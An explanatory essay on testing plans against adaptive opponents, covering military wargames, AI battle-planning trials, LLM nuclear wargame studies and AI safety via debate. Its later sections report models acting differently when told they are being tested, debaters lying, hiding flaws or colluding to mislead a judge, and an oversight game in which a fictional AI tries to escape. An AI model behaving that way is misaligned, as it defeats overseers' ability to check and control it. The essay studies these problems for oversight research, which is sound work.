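The staff tests the remaining plans by playing them out in turns. It states its first action, an officer playing the enemy (usually someone from the intelligence section) gives a reaction, and the staff answers with a counteraction. Under military doctrine, staffs should consider both the enemy's most likely course of action and its most dangerous one.

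In the convoy example, suppose the enemy can set an ambush on only one of the two roads. The staff estimates how many trucks the convoy would lose in each case.

| Convoy's route | Ambush on the northern road | Ambush on the southern road |
|---|---|---|
| Northern road | 20 | 4 |
| Southern road | 2 | 30 |

The intelligence officer thinks there is an 80% chance of an ambush on the northern road, because it is the main highway. If that estimate is right, the convoy would lose an average of 16.8 trucks on the northern road and 7.6 on the southern one, so it should go south. But if the staff prepares for the enemy's most dangerous reaction to each plan, it should send the convoy north, where it would lose at most 20 trucks, compared with 30 on the southern road.

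The southern road is better on average only if the chance of a northern ambush is above 59%. Two competent staffs could agree on every number in the table and still recommend different roads because only one of them trusts its intelligence officer.

A staff that could keep its choice secret might do better by randomising, like the guard at the two airport terminals. Going north with 64% probability limits the average loss to about 13.5 trucks wherever the enemy waits. In practice the staff recommends one plan, and a commander who lost 30 trucks after choosing a route at random would find that hard to explain.

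The officer who plays the enemy has read the plan, so he or she may know more than the real enemy does. But the officer had the same training as the rest of the staff and may overlook the same possibilities. For example, the real enemy might ignore the convoy and attack the depot that the convoy's escort has just left. If nobody at the table thinks of that, both routes will look safer than they are.

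### The Air Force's test of machine planners

In a US Air Force experiment in Las Vegas in September 2025, AI planning tools seemed to do much better than people. The experiment was the third in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Six companies and one Air Force team supplied tools, and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were "viable and tactically valid". The machines were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and valid.

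*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither account names the scorers, defines "viable" or "tactically valid", gives the number of plans, or mentions whether the scorers knew which plans came from machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said the tools considered risk, fuel, time limits, the mix of forces and the routes. Apart from risk, a staff can check most of these factors without a model of the enemy.

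Neither account describes an enemy reacting to the plans. A reaction would matter little in some of the problems, such as finding new bases for aircraft whose home airfield had been damaged, but a great deal in others, such as planning an airstrike. The participants received spreadsheets with each weapon's probability of defeating a given target. Known odds can represent a missile that sometimes misses, but not a commander who moves the target. The organisers added weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The same method could be used to add enemy reactions.

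The 97% figure therefore seems to measure mainly whether a plan could work as written. That is useful, since more than half of the human plans apparently failed this test, but it doesn't show that the machines' plans would have beaten an enemy who adapted to them.

The human planners also worked under several handicaps, which Ohlund described to Breaking Defense:

- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare.
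- They had one hour, and the organisers put them under stress on purpose.
- They normally use classified networks with real performance data. The experiment used unclassified substitutes so that the companies could take part.
- People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which many of the people forgot or misremembered under pressure.

The company with the best tool had also rewritten the briefing so that its software could read it, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written passages. Some of the 97% is therefore due to human preparation. The comparison is uneven in another way, because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Neither account gives the other tools' scores, which would show whether machines in general did better.

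The human planners might not have won even under fairer conditions. Real crises are stressful and unfamiliar too, which gives an advantage to software that retains every page of a briefing. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

### More plans than anyone can check

The previous run, DASH 2, went less well. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude said not all the machine plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

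Catching that error requires someone who knows sensors and has time to look, but it doesn't require a model of the enemy. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* is more favourable, describing the software's accuracy as on par with people's. It also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, an officer would need about five hours to review one tool's solutions to a single problem.

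In one case, 70% of an algorithm's plans were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Out of 300 plans, the number of invalid ones would fall from 90 to fewer than 30. The officer would still have to find those, or use a second program to screen for them. That program could check fuel and sensors quickly, but it would need assumptions about the enemy to rank the plans that passed.

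The Army has since tried its own planning system, COA-GPT, during a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. The U.S. Army says the system could shorten planning from hours or days to seconds, and leaders can explain what they want by drawing on a shared map. It is meant to help soldiers write and compare plans. The Army's announcement includes no performance results, so it offers no evidence of how good the plans are or how well the system ranks them. Researchers on the project also want to learn which skills planners will need once a machine writes the first draft.

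### Who decides what happened?

In a wargame, people who want to win play the enemy, which reduces the danger that a staff will assume the enemy does what suits its plan. An *adjudicator*, either a person or a system, still has to decide what happens when the two sides meet.

Georg von Reisswitz, a Prussian officer, published a wargame in 1824 in which umpires rolled dice and looked up the losses in tables. Later in the century, other officers found this too slow and let an experienced umpire decide. Modern games use both methods, often with a computer in place of the tables. A table applies the same assumptions every time but may leave out an unusual tactic. An umpire can consider the tactic, but another umpire might rule differently.

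These rulings can determine which plan looks best. In the convoy example, the 30 trucks lost on the southern road were an estimate. If an adjudicator ruled that such an ambush would destroy 15, the southern road would be the better choice under both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy reaction. A judge deciding whether to trust the game's result therefore has to check how the adjudicator arrived at the number.

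The best-known dispute about adjudication followed Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise that combined real troops with computer simulation. It had about 13,500 participants and cost around $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side couldn't intercept them. When he concluded an attack was coming, he struck first with missiles and small boats and sank more than a dozen simulated warships, including an aircraft carrier.

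The organisers put the fleet back in the game and continued. They then limited what Van Riper's side could do, for instance by forbidding it to fire on aircraft bringing in American troops. Van Riper gave up his command in protest, and the American side eventually won. The official report later acknowledged that the organisers had restricted the enemy so much that the result was scripted.

The organisers had a practical reason to restart. Thousands of real troops were available for only a few weeks, and ending the exercise after the first battle would have left most of its planned tests undone, which justified continuing. But Van Riper had done what a good red team does, and the organisers responded by removing the moves that had succeeded, so the later victory should not be treated as evidence that the American plans worked.

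His early success isn't conclusive either. A simulation calculated how many missiles got past the ships' defences, and if it overrated the missiles, the attack looked more effective than a real one would have been. To settle the matter, someone would have had to inspect the simulation's assumptions or rerun the simulated attack with different ones.

In April 2026, the Marine Corps' programme manager for wargaming reported in *Wargaming Capability (WGC) Program Overview* (Taylor, 2026) that the Corps had cancelled its original system. The requirements for a replacement include access to the "black box" of model data, so that the Marines can verify it. This would let a judge see how a simulation calculates losses, but not whether a real enemy would fight as the players did.

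### Nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games

Large human wargames are expensive and rarely repeated, but AI models can play both sides many times, so researchers can count how often something happens. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

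Both sides chose their actions at the same time from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Before choosing, each model had to assess the situation and predict the opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and separately chose what to do, so it could bluff. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one. Only that model knew the change was an accident.

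At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, or 20 of 21 according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. A summary from King's College London, Payne's university, instead says the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. In Payne's results, at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both sides did in 95%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because the accident rule escalated a less extreme action that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

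The models' success depended heavily on whether the game had a time limit. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. In every game that had a deadline, it used nuclear weapons as the deadline approached. These samples are small, and Payne notes that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

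An enemy's record can also mislead, as it did in the deadline games. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11. It noted that GPT-5.2 had not carried out a recent nuclear threat and concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude's inference was reasonable given the earlier turns, but in those turns GPT-5.2 still had time to recover by other means. Gemini made a similar mistake twice. In one case, it wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

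A judge reading these explanations before the final turn might well have approved them. A military staff takes the same risk when it predicts how an enemy will behave in war from how it behaved in peacetime.

### What happens without an explicit objective?

Other researchers have found much less escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) placed two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. At first the AI players set their own goals. They avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

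League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games comes from the objectives that designers give the models, not from the models' dispositions. They are replying partly to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who attribute escalation to training data that contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about how crises end peacefully.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell from their results which of these explanations is right. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. The players had no assigned goals in the first two versions, and they could describe any move instead of choosing from a list. A list that includes many nuclear options might make nuclear use seem like a normal part of the game.

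Even a few runs can make some rates of nuclear use very unlikely, however. If the true rate under League and Dawson's first set of rules were 95%, the chance of three peaceful runs in a row would be about one in 8,000. If it were 30%, the chance would be about one in three. So the contrast with Payne's games is unlikely to be luck, but the true rate could still be far from zero, and the runs don't show which difference in design mattered.

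Payne's games offer some support for both explanations. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour dramatically, which suggests that the rules matter. He also assigned roles in his prompts and told some players that their opportunity might not come again, which Claude quoted as a reason to press its advantage. But models behaved differently in the same scenario. In a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, 40 turns passed without nuclear use, which happened in none of the other 20 games.

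Researchers could separate the explanations by running four versions of one crisis, varying whether the models are assigned an objective and whether they are given a list of moves. They would need to run each version many times with several models. If only the objective mattered, the list would make no difference and the models would behave alike.

Other experiments show that wording alone can have large effects on how models respond. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more often after a prompt that emphasised coercion. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), all 20 models became less willing to start a war when told that they were being tested for alignment. For nine of them, the most important factor changed from the chance of success to civilian victims. The researchers do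 not claim that the models were deceptive, but a judge who used such a test to predict how a model would behave in a planning office could be badly wrong.

Asking a model directly may not help. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refuse to answer when asked whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine tested would decide if the question were posed as a move in an academic game. The study gives every model the same nine rounds of history and asks only for the tenth move, varying the language of the prompt. This makes comparisons cleaner because a model's earlier choices can't affect the result, but it also means the opponent never responds to the model.

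*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that people and models both chose more severe actions in the second round of a simulated crisis than in the first, so escalation by models isn't necessarily peculiar to AI. League and Dawson note that wargames in general encourage players to act more than real crises do. One reason may be that players don't want to spend the game waiting.

### Marines against a machine

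The Marine Corps has announced a tournament that should produce many more games between people and an AI opponent. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that the tournament will run online from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. The AI, from the company Strategy Robot, uses methods from computational game theory to choose and adapt its plans. One scenario is a battle between two aircraft carrier groups, and the other involves drone swarms.

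The scoring will make the results harder to interpret because it rewards people who play more often. Participants must play at least five games in each scenario, and only their best five scores in each will count, according to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026). Suppose a player's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The player can expect a result of 50 after five games but about 62 after 20, without having improved. The scoring also ignores a player's worst games, which matter more than the best ones to anyone choosing a commander for a single battle.

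The full record of games would be more informative than the standings. It could show whether people find a weakness in the program and keep exploiting it, as the Go player did against KataGo, and whether one side of a scenario has an advantage. In a separate tournament for human players, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Road to the Commandant's Cup Wargaming Tournament* (2026), opponents cancel any such advantage by playing two games at once, with each player taking a different side in each game.

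Participants in the tournament against the machine will also be able to discuss their completed games with a language model that points out strengths and weaknesses. Judging those moves requires knowing how the opponent would have replied to other moves, as well as the record of the game. In principle, this is easier to find out with a program than with a person, because the organisers could restart a game from an earlier point, try the other move several times and see what the program does. This would show which move was better against Strategy Robot's program under the simulation's rules, though a human enemy might reply differently.

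### Attacks that never come

Some military plans aim to prevent a battle, such as stationing troops on an ally's border to deter a neighbour from invading. Years without an invasion are only weak evidence that the troops prevented one, because the neighbour may never have intended to invade. The neighbour also has little reason to reveal its intentions, since admitting that the troops deterred it would make it look weak.

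Historians sometimes find the answer in archives, but they often can't even agree on which cases to count. The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compiled a list of several dozen crises in which one country tried to deter an attack on another. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined the list and rejected most of the cases, often because they found no good evidence that anyone had seriously intended to attack.

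Studying only visible crises creates another problem, which the political scientist James Fearon analysed in 2002. Countries decide whether to start a crisis partly by considering how likely the other side is to fight, so a strong public commitment discourages most potential attackers before a crisis begins. Those that start one anyway are unusually determined, and a further warning is less likely to stop them.

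The invented figures below show how the visible record can mislead. They compare 100 governments that want to attack a country with a defence treaty and 100 that want to attack a country without one.

| | Target has a treaty | Target has no treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that start a crisis | 10 | 50 |
| Governments that back down after a warning | 2 | 30 |
| Governments that attack | 8 | 20 |
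| Share of warnings that fail | 80% | 40% |

The treaty prevented 12 attacks, and most of its effect was on the 90 governments that never started a crisis. A historian would have trouble distinguishing them from governments that never wanted to attack. A judge who studied only the crises would see warnings fail twice as often when there was a treaty, and might wrongly conclude that treaties weaken deterrence.

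Simulations can remove part of this difficulty because researchers can read what the players were planning. Payne found that opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or uses for which he could observe the next move, and after 18% of those that involved actual use of tactical nuclear weapons or anything more extreme. However, every game began with a crisis under way, so these games, like the visible crises in the table, can't show how many opponents a nuclear arsenal would have discouraged from starting one. Some of the models that de-escalated might also have done so without a threat.

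Payne raises a related doubt about human restraint. No country has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, but that might be because leaders consider it unthinkable, because deterrence works or because the world has been lucky. If a crisis had ended in nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it.

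## Can a debate between AI systems replace a judge who cannot play?

AI researchers have proposed using debate to supervise systems that are more capable than their judges. One system defends a move, another presents the most damaging reply it can find, and the judge decides which system is right. Military staffs test plans in a similar way. One officer plays the enemy, and the commander only has to follow the exchange.

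In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the best-known version of debate between AI systems. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. The systems choose their own answers, which can be the same. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may be true for some kinds of question and false for others.

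### Following one line of play

A beginner at Go has no way to judge a superhuman program's move. But a second copy of the program can play the best reply it can find, and the two copies can continue to the end of the game. The beginner then only has to count the score.

The move's quality depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, but the beginner sees only one path through it. That path is still informative, because either side would have played a better reply if it had known one.

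Debates in words can work the same way. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither side mentions beaches because neither expects them to decide the debate. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bob only had to show that Bali was better than Alaska.

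A debate might have helped the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess moves. They sometimes rejected a good move because they couldn't see the continuation, and an opposing system would have forced AlphaZero to show it. But the debate would have to start from the move in question because, as Irving and colleagues note, an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes.

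### What a fast judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues estimate the method's limits by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. On its own, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one system shows it a solution, it can also settle problems like Sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check. Each further turn of debate can allow it to settle harder problems.

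If both systems debate perfectly and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A short debate can settle a huge calculation, such as counting the prime numbers below 2^100. Alice states the total and how many primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they continue. After 100 steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

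Open games such as chess and Go fit this result well. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) explain in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* that PSPACE can be defined using two-player games in which both sides see everything and the number of moves is limited. Two systems can debate who should win such a game by playing it, and the judge only needs to know the rules.

Perfect debaters might need an impossible amount of computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses this with protocols that give the side arguing for the correct answer the advantage even if its computing power is limited.

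Even debaters who play perfectly may lie. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) analyses debaters who know which of two answers is correct. Each mainly wants the judge to pick its own answer, but slightly prefers the judge to be wrong. The true answer is slightly easier to support with evidence. With two debaters, both tell the truth, because if one lied, the other could win alone by being honest. With three, all of them give the same wrong answer, so no debate takes place. If the truth is instead slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right, two debaters lie, while three are honest. The model is very simplified, but it shows that adding a debater can make the result worse.

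### Debating a bluff

A single line of play is a poor way to judge a bluff with the Jack in Kuhn poker. If the challenging system can choose the opponent's card, it will pick the King, call and win 2 chips, so every bluff will look like a mistake. If the systems deal the card at random, they are playing another hand, and luck may decide the debate.

The two systems could debate a whole strategy instead. Suppose the defender claims that the player who always bets the Jack and the King loses at most 0.056 chips per hand. The challenger describes a complete reply, which includes calling every bet with the Queen, and claims that it wins 0.278 chips per hand. Over the six equally likely deals, they disagree about whether the opponent wins at most 0.33 chips in total or 1.67.

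The defender now has to split its total between the first three deals and the other three. The challenger says which figure is wrong, and they divide that group again. Eventually they disagree about one deal, such as the Jack against the Queen. The judge can see that the first player bets and the opponent calls and wins 2 chips.

Irving and colleagues describe this way of debating an average, and in principle it could greatly reduce the judge's work in larger games. In limit hold'em, for example, repeatedly halving the set of states would leave a single state after about 59 steps. But the challenger would still have to find the damaging reply and calculate the totals, and both systems would need to describe each group of states in terms the judge could understand.

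Both systems must also commit to their strategies before the questioning starts. Otherwise the defender could claim to bluff often when the challenger's strategy is to fold, and rarely when it is to call.

Commitment made a large difference in Irving and colleagues' experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, also a program, saw only the few pixels that they revealed.

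| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest program wins if the liar can change its claim | Honest program wins if the liar must commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The programs in this experiment could choose which pixels to show but couldn't misreport them. A poker debate has the same protection if the judge can check the cards and the committed strategies.

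### Questioning the debaters separately

Theorists studied a related method, called a *refereed game*, long before anyone proposed it for AI. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) describes it as a conversation between a fast judge and two competing provers, which are systems with unlimited computing power. One prover argues for yes and the other for no. The judge questions each privately, so neither knows what the other was asked or how it answered.

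Private questioning helps because a prover that can't hear the other's answers can't adjust its own to fit them. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) reports Feige and Kilian's results that one round of private questions is enough for PSPACE and that polynomially many rounds are enough for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

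| What the judge has | Problems a fast judge can settle |
|---|---|
| No help | P |
| A solution from one system | NP |
| An open debate with polynomially many turns | PSPACE |
| One private round with two competing systems | PSPACE |
| Polynomially many private rounds | EXP |

Gutoski and Watrous noted in 2004 that little was known about the cases in between, such as a fixed number of rounds greater than one.

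These results don't solve the problem of hidden information, because both provers know everything about the question and only their conversations with the judge are secret. Private questioning can expose a prover that lies about the best reply in a poker game whose rules and strategies are known, but it can't reveal the lowest price a car seller would accept if neither prover knows it.

The judge also needs the prover on the correct side to follow the protocol honestly. Kol and Raz suggest that a client could send the same computation to two competing cloud services and trust the answer if at least one is reliable. Two AI systems with similar training may make the same mistake, in which case neither is reliable.

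### Exchanging short lists of strategies

A judge may need much less questioning if an approximate answer is good enough. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues) studies games in which a short program can calculate the payoff for any pair of strategies, but the full table of payoffs is far too large to write down. For example, if each player makes 100 yes-or-no choices in advance, each has 2^100 strategies.

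Calculating the exact value of such a game is EXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in EXP, so no polynomial-time method can solve it in general. Two provers questioned privately could still settle it in theory, because their method covers every problem in EXP.

Approximating the value to within a fixed margin is complete for the complexity class promise-S2p. For problems in this class, each side submits one written argument and a fast judge compares them. The side that is right has an argument that wins whatever the other side submits. "Promise" means the judge has to be correct only when the true value isn't too close to the figure in dispute.

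In these games, each side's argument can be a list of the strategies it would choose between at random. The judge averages the payoffs over every pairing.

In the airport example with two terminals and one guard, an attack on an unguarded terminal causes a loss of 4 at A and 1 at B. Suppose the question is whether the guard can keep the expected loss below 0.9. The guard's side submits the list A, A, A, A, B. If the attacker's side submits A, B, B, B, B, there are 25 pairings. In 16 of them, the guard is at A and the attack is on B, for a loss of 1. In one, the guard is at B and the attack is on A, for a loss of 4. The others cause no loss, so the average is 20/25, or 0.8.

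Any other list from the attacker's side would give the same average, so the judge can confirm that the guard can keep the loss below 0.9. If the question were whether the guard could keep the loss below 0.7, the attacker's list would show that the guard could not, because its average is 0.8 whatever the guard's side submits.

In a large game, the best mix might involve an enormous number of strategies, but a fairly short list can come close to it. If payoffs are 0 or 1 and each side has n strategies, a list of length

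k ≥ ln(n) / (2ε²)

is enough to come within ε of the best guarantee. With 2^100 strategies and a margin of 0.05, that is about 13,900 entries. Doubling the number of strategies in the game adds only about 139. The judge then has to average roughly 190 million payoffs, which a computer can do easily.

A fixed margin is less useful when the value is tiny, as it often is in poker, where an advantage of a few hundredths of a chip can matter. Fortnow and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, it is harder to approximate the value to within a percentage of itself.

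Each strategy on the list must also be short enough to write down. A complete strategy for limit hold'em covers trillions of decision points, so the systems would have to submit programs that play the game. The judge would then learn which side had the better short programs, which is not quite the same as learning the value of the game.

Open debate, private questioning and exchanging lists work only if the judge can calculate the payoff once both sides' choices are known. The rules of poker are enough for this, but in a war the judge would need an adjudicator or a simulation, and the debate would be only as reliable as that adjudicator or simulation.

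### The real opponent is not in the debate

Even a judge who can calculate every payoff may not know which opponent the player faces. Suppose two systems debate whether 8,000 euros was a good offer for a used car. One argues that the seller would have accepted 7,500, and the other disagrees. Neither knows the seller's minimum price, so the debate can't establish it. Irving and colleagues compare this to debating how a coin landed when nobody ever reveals the coin.

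The debaters can still help the judge weigh the evidence. One might find that similar cars sold for 7,600 euros last month, and the other might point out that those cars had higher mileage. But a debate works best when a single point settles it, and a prediction about the seller usually combines several weak clues. Irving and colleagues suggest making the debaters state their confidence in each point, so that their opponents can attack only exaggerated claims. They add that people often find arguments about probabilities hard to judge.

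They also suggest rewarding a debater who successfully argues that the question can't be answered. The debater has to justify this, because otherwise claiming ignorance would win every debate. In Kuhn poker, a debater could show that bluffing with the Jack beats checking if the opponent calls with the Queen less than a third of the time. If the debater also shows that nobody knows how often this opponent calls with it, the judge learns which fact to look for.

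Playing the opponent's side also works less well outside zero-sum games. In a chess debate, the system that plays Black has the same goal as a real opponent. In a negotiation, a system that plays the seller can win the debate by refusing every offer, which few real sellers would do. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that any two-player zero-sum game can serve as a debate about who wins it, but few problems take that form.

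The developers could reward the system for predicting the seller accurately instead of for defeating the buyer. Someone would then have to check its predictions, but the judge can't see what the seller would have done.

Chance events cause a further problem, even when everyone knows the odds. Suppose a wargame contains 20 clashes and each side has an even chance of winning each one. A system that can choose the results could describe its side winning all 20. Each victory is plausible on its own, but the chance of winning them all is about one in a million. Irving and colleagues consider fixing all the random results in advance as part of the question, but they doubt that practical systems could learn to debate well under that rule.

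### Flaws that neither side can find

A debate can also fail when all the relevant facts are available, because the challenger may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters that revealed this problem, which they call *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument whose fatal flaw was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, according to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of the post.

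Suppose a debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The challenger may know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of very large numbers. If only one of the ranges contains a factor, the challenger has to guess which, and a random guess is wrong 999 times in 1,000. After a wrong guess, the debate moves to a range where the dishonest debater's claim is true.

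The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. A system defending a military plan could divide it into 1,000 claims about possible enemy reactions, one of them false. The challenger might have good reasons to distrust the whole plan and still lose the debate because it attacked the wrong claim.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a partial solution. One system, the prover, still divides its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then has to show that these probabilities are wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the flaw is either. If the prover tries the same trick at the next stage, a claim divided into q parts causes an error of at most 1/q² in the estimator's probability, or one in a million for 1,000 parts.

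This protocol requires the honest system to have computing power comparable to its opponent's. It also assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An average over 1,000 poker deals can be stable, because small errors in the estimate for each deal produce only a small error in the average. A claim that a plan survives all of 1,000 possible enemy reactions is much more sensitive. If the plan has an independent 99.9% chance of surviving each reaction, it has only a 37% chance of surviving them all, but raising each estimate by a tenth of a percentage point would make success look certain.

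Probabilities don't help when both systems are confident and wrong. KataGo, for example, usually predicted a win even when it was about to lose a large ring of stones. If two copies of KataGo had debated those positions, the challenger would probably not have shown the winning attack, and the beginner counting the score would have approved a losing move.

Using two copies is still the natural choice, because a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent can't refute, as Irving and colleagues warn. They also suggest letting each system see the other's internal activity. This would make deliberate lies easy to detect, though perhaps still hard to refute. It wouldn't reveal an attack that neither system had thought of.

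### Tests with stronger and weaker models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games. In each game, one model plays the overseer and the other tries to defeat it.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
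| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The gap is a difference in ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. The researchers used these ratings as a rough measure of general ability. Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of comparisons.

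The researchers had the models play one another and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role in each game. They then fitted lines showing how these ratings changed with general ability. The percentages come from those lines, not from counting wins between models 400 points apart.

Next, they used the lines to estimate the success of a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the probability for the whole chain is

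success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the overseer's estimated chance of winning at that step. For example, two steps with a 70% chance each give 49%. The researchers calculated the result for up to 20 steps and reported the best. The table therefore gives the most favourable estimate for each game.

The estimates also extend beyond the data. The models had ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The calculation assumes that the lines continue unchanged for stronger models.

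A judge who chose between the debaters by tossing a coin would be right half the time, and debate's estimated advantage over chance is only 1.7 percentage points. Random play almost never wins the other three games in the table, so debate's much higher percentage isn't directly comparable with theirs.

The underlying debate results were more encouraging than that figure suggests. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were generally better judges, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth, neither judges nor debaters improved much. The researchers used only 20 questions from each set, most of them about facts, texts or logic rather than strategy. They also assigned the debaters opposing sides, whereas Irving and colleagues would let both give the same answer.

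Like poker, Mafia has hidden information. One of the six players is secretly hostile, and the others, the overseers, have to identify that player from what everyone says and does. Players in both roles did better as their general ability increased, and the overseers improved faster. But all the games had the same number of players and the same roles, and Engels and colleagues say other arrangements could give different results.

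In Wargames, another AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was the narrator. Each side submitted five actions per turn, and the narrator decided what happened. After five turns, it also ruled on whether the fictional AI had escaped. The 9.4% estimate therefore depends on one model's judgement of what would work.

The narrator introduced a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot site, in 12% of the games. Stronger models did no better than weaker ones at playing the AI that was trying to escape. Greater ability may not help, or the narrator may have been unable to recognise a better plan. Running the same games with several narrators would help separate these explanations.

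Engels and colleagues acknowledge several other limitations. They told the models to play hostile roles, and a model with hostile aims may behave differently. They tested only single steps of oversight, so mistakes in a real chain might build up or cancel out in ways that the multiplication doesn't account for. They also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which their version of debate doesn't prevent.

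Other evidence about debate is mixed. Engels and colleagues cite studies in which judges became more accurate after interacting with stronger models. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) cites a study in which single-turn debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

Researchers could test debate on strategic questions more directly in Kuhn poker. Two strong models could argue before a weaker judge about whether a bluff was right, with the opponent's calling rate disclosed in half the debates. If debate works as intended, the judge should usually be right when the rate is known. When the rate is hidden, the best result is for the debaters to convince the judge that the answer depends on it. A judge who became confident either way would have been misled, even if the answer happened to be correct.

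## When can a move be approved without predicting the opponent?

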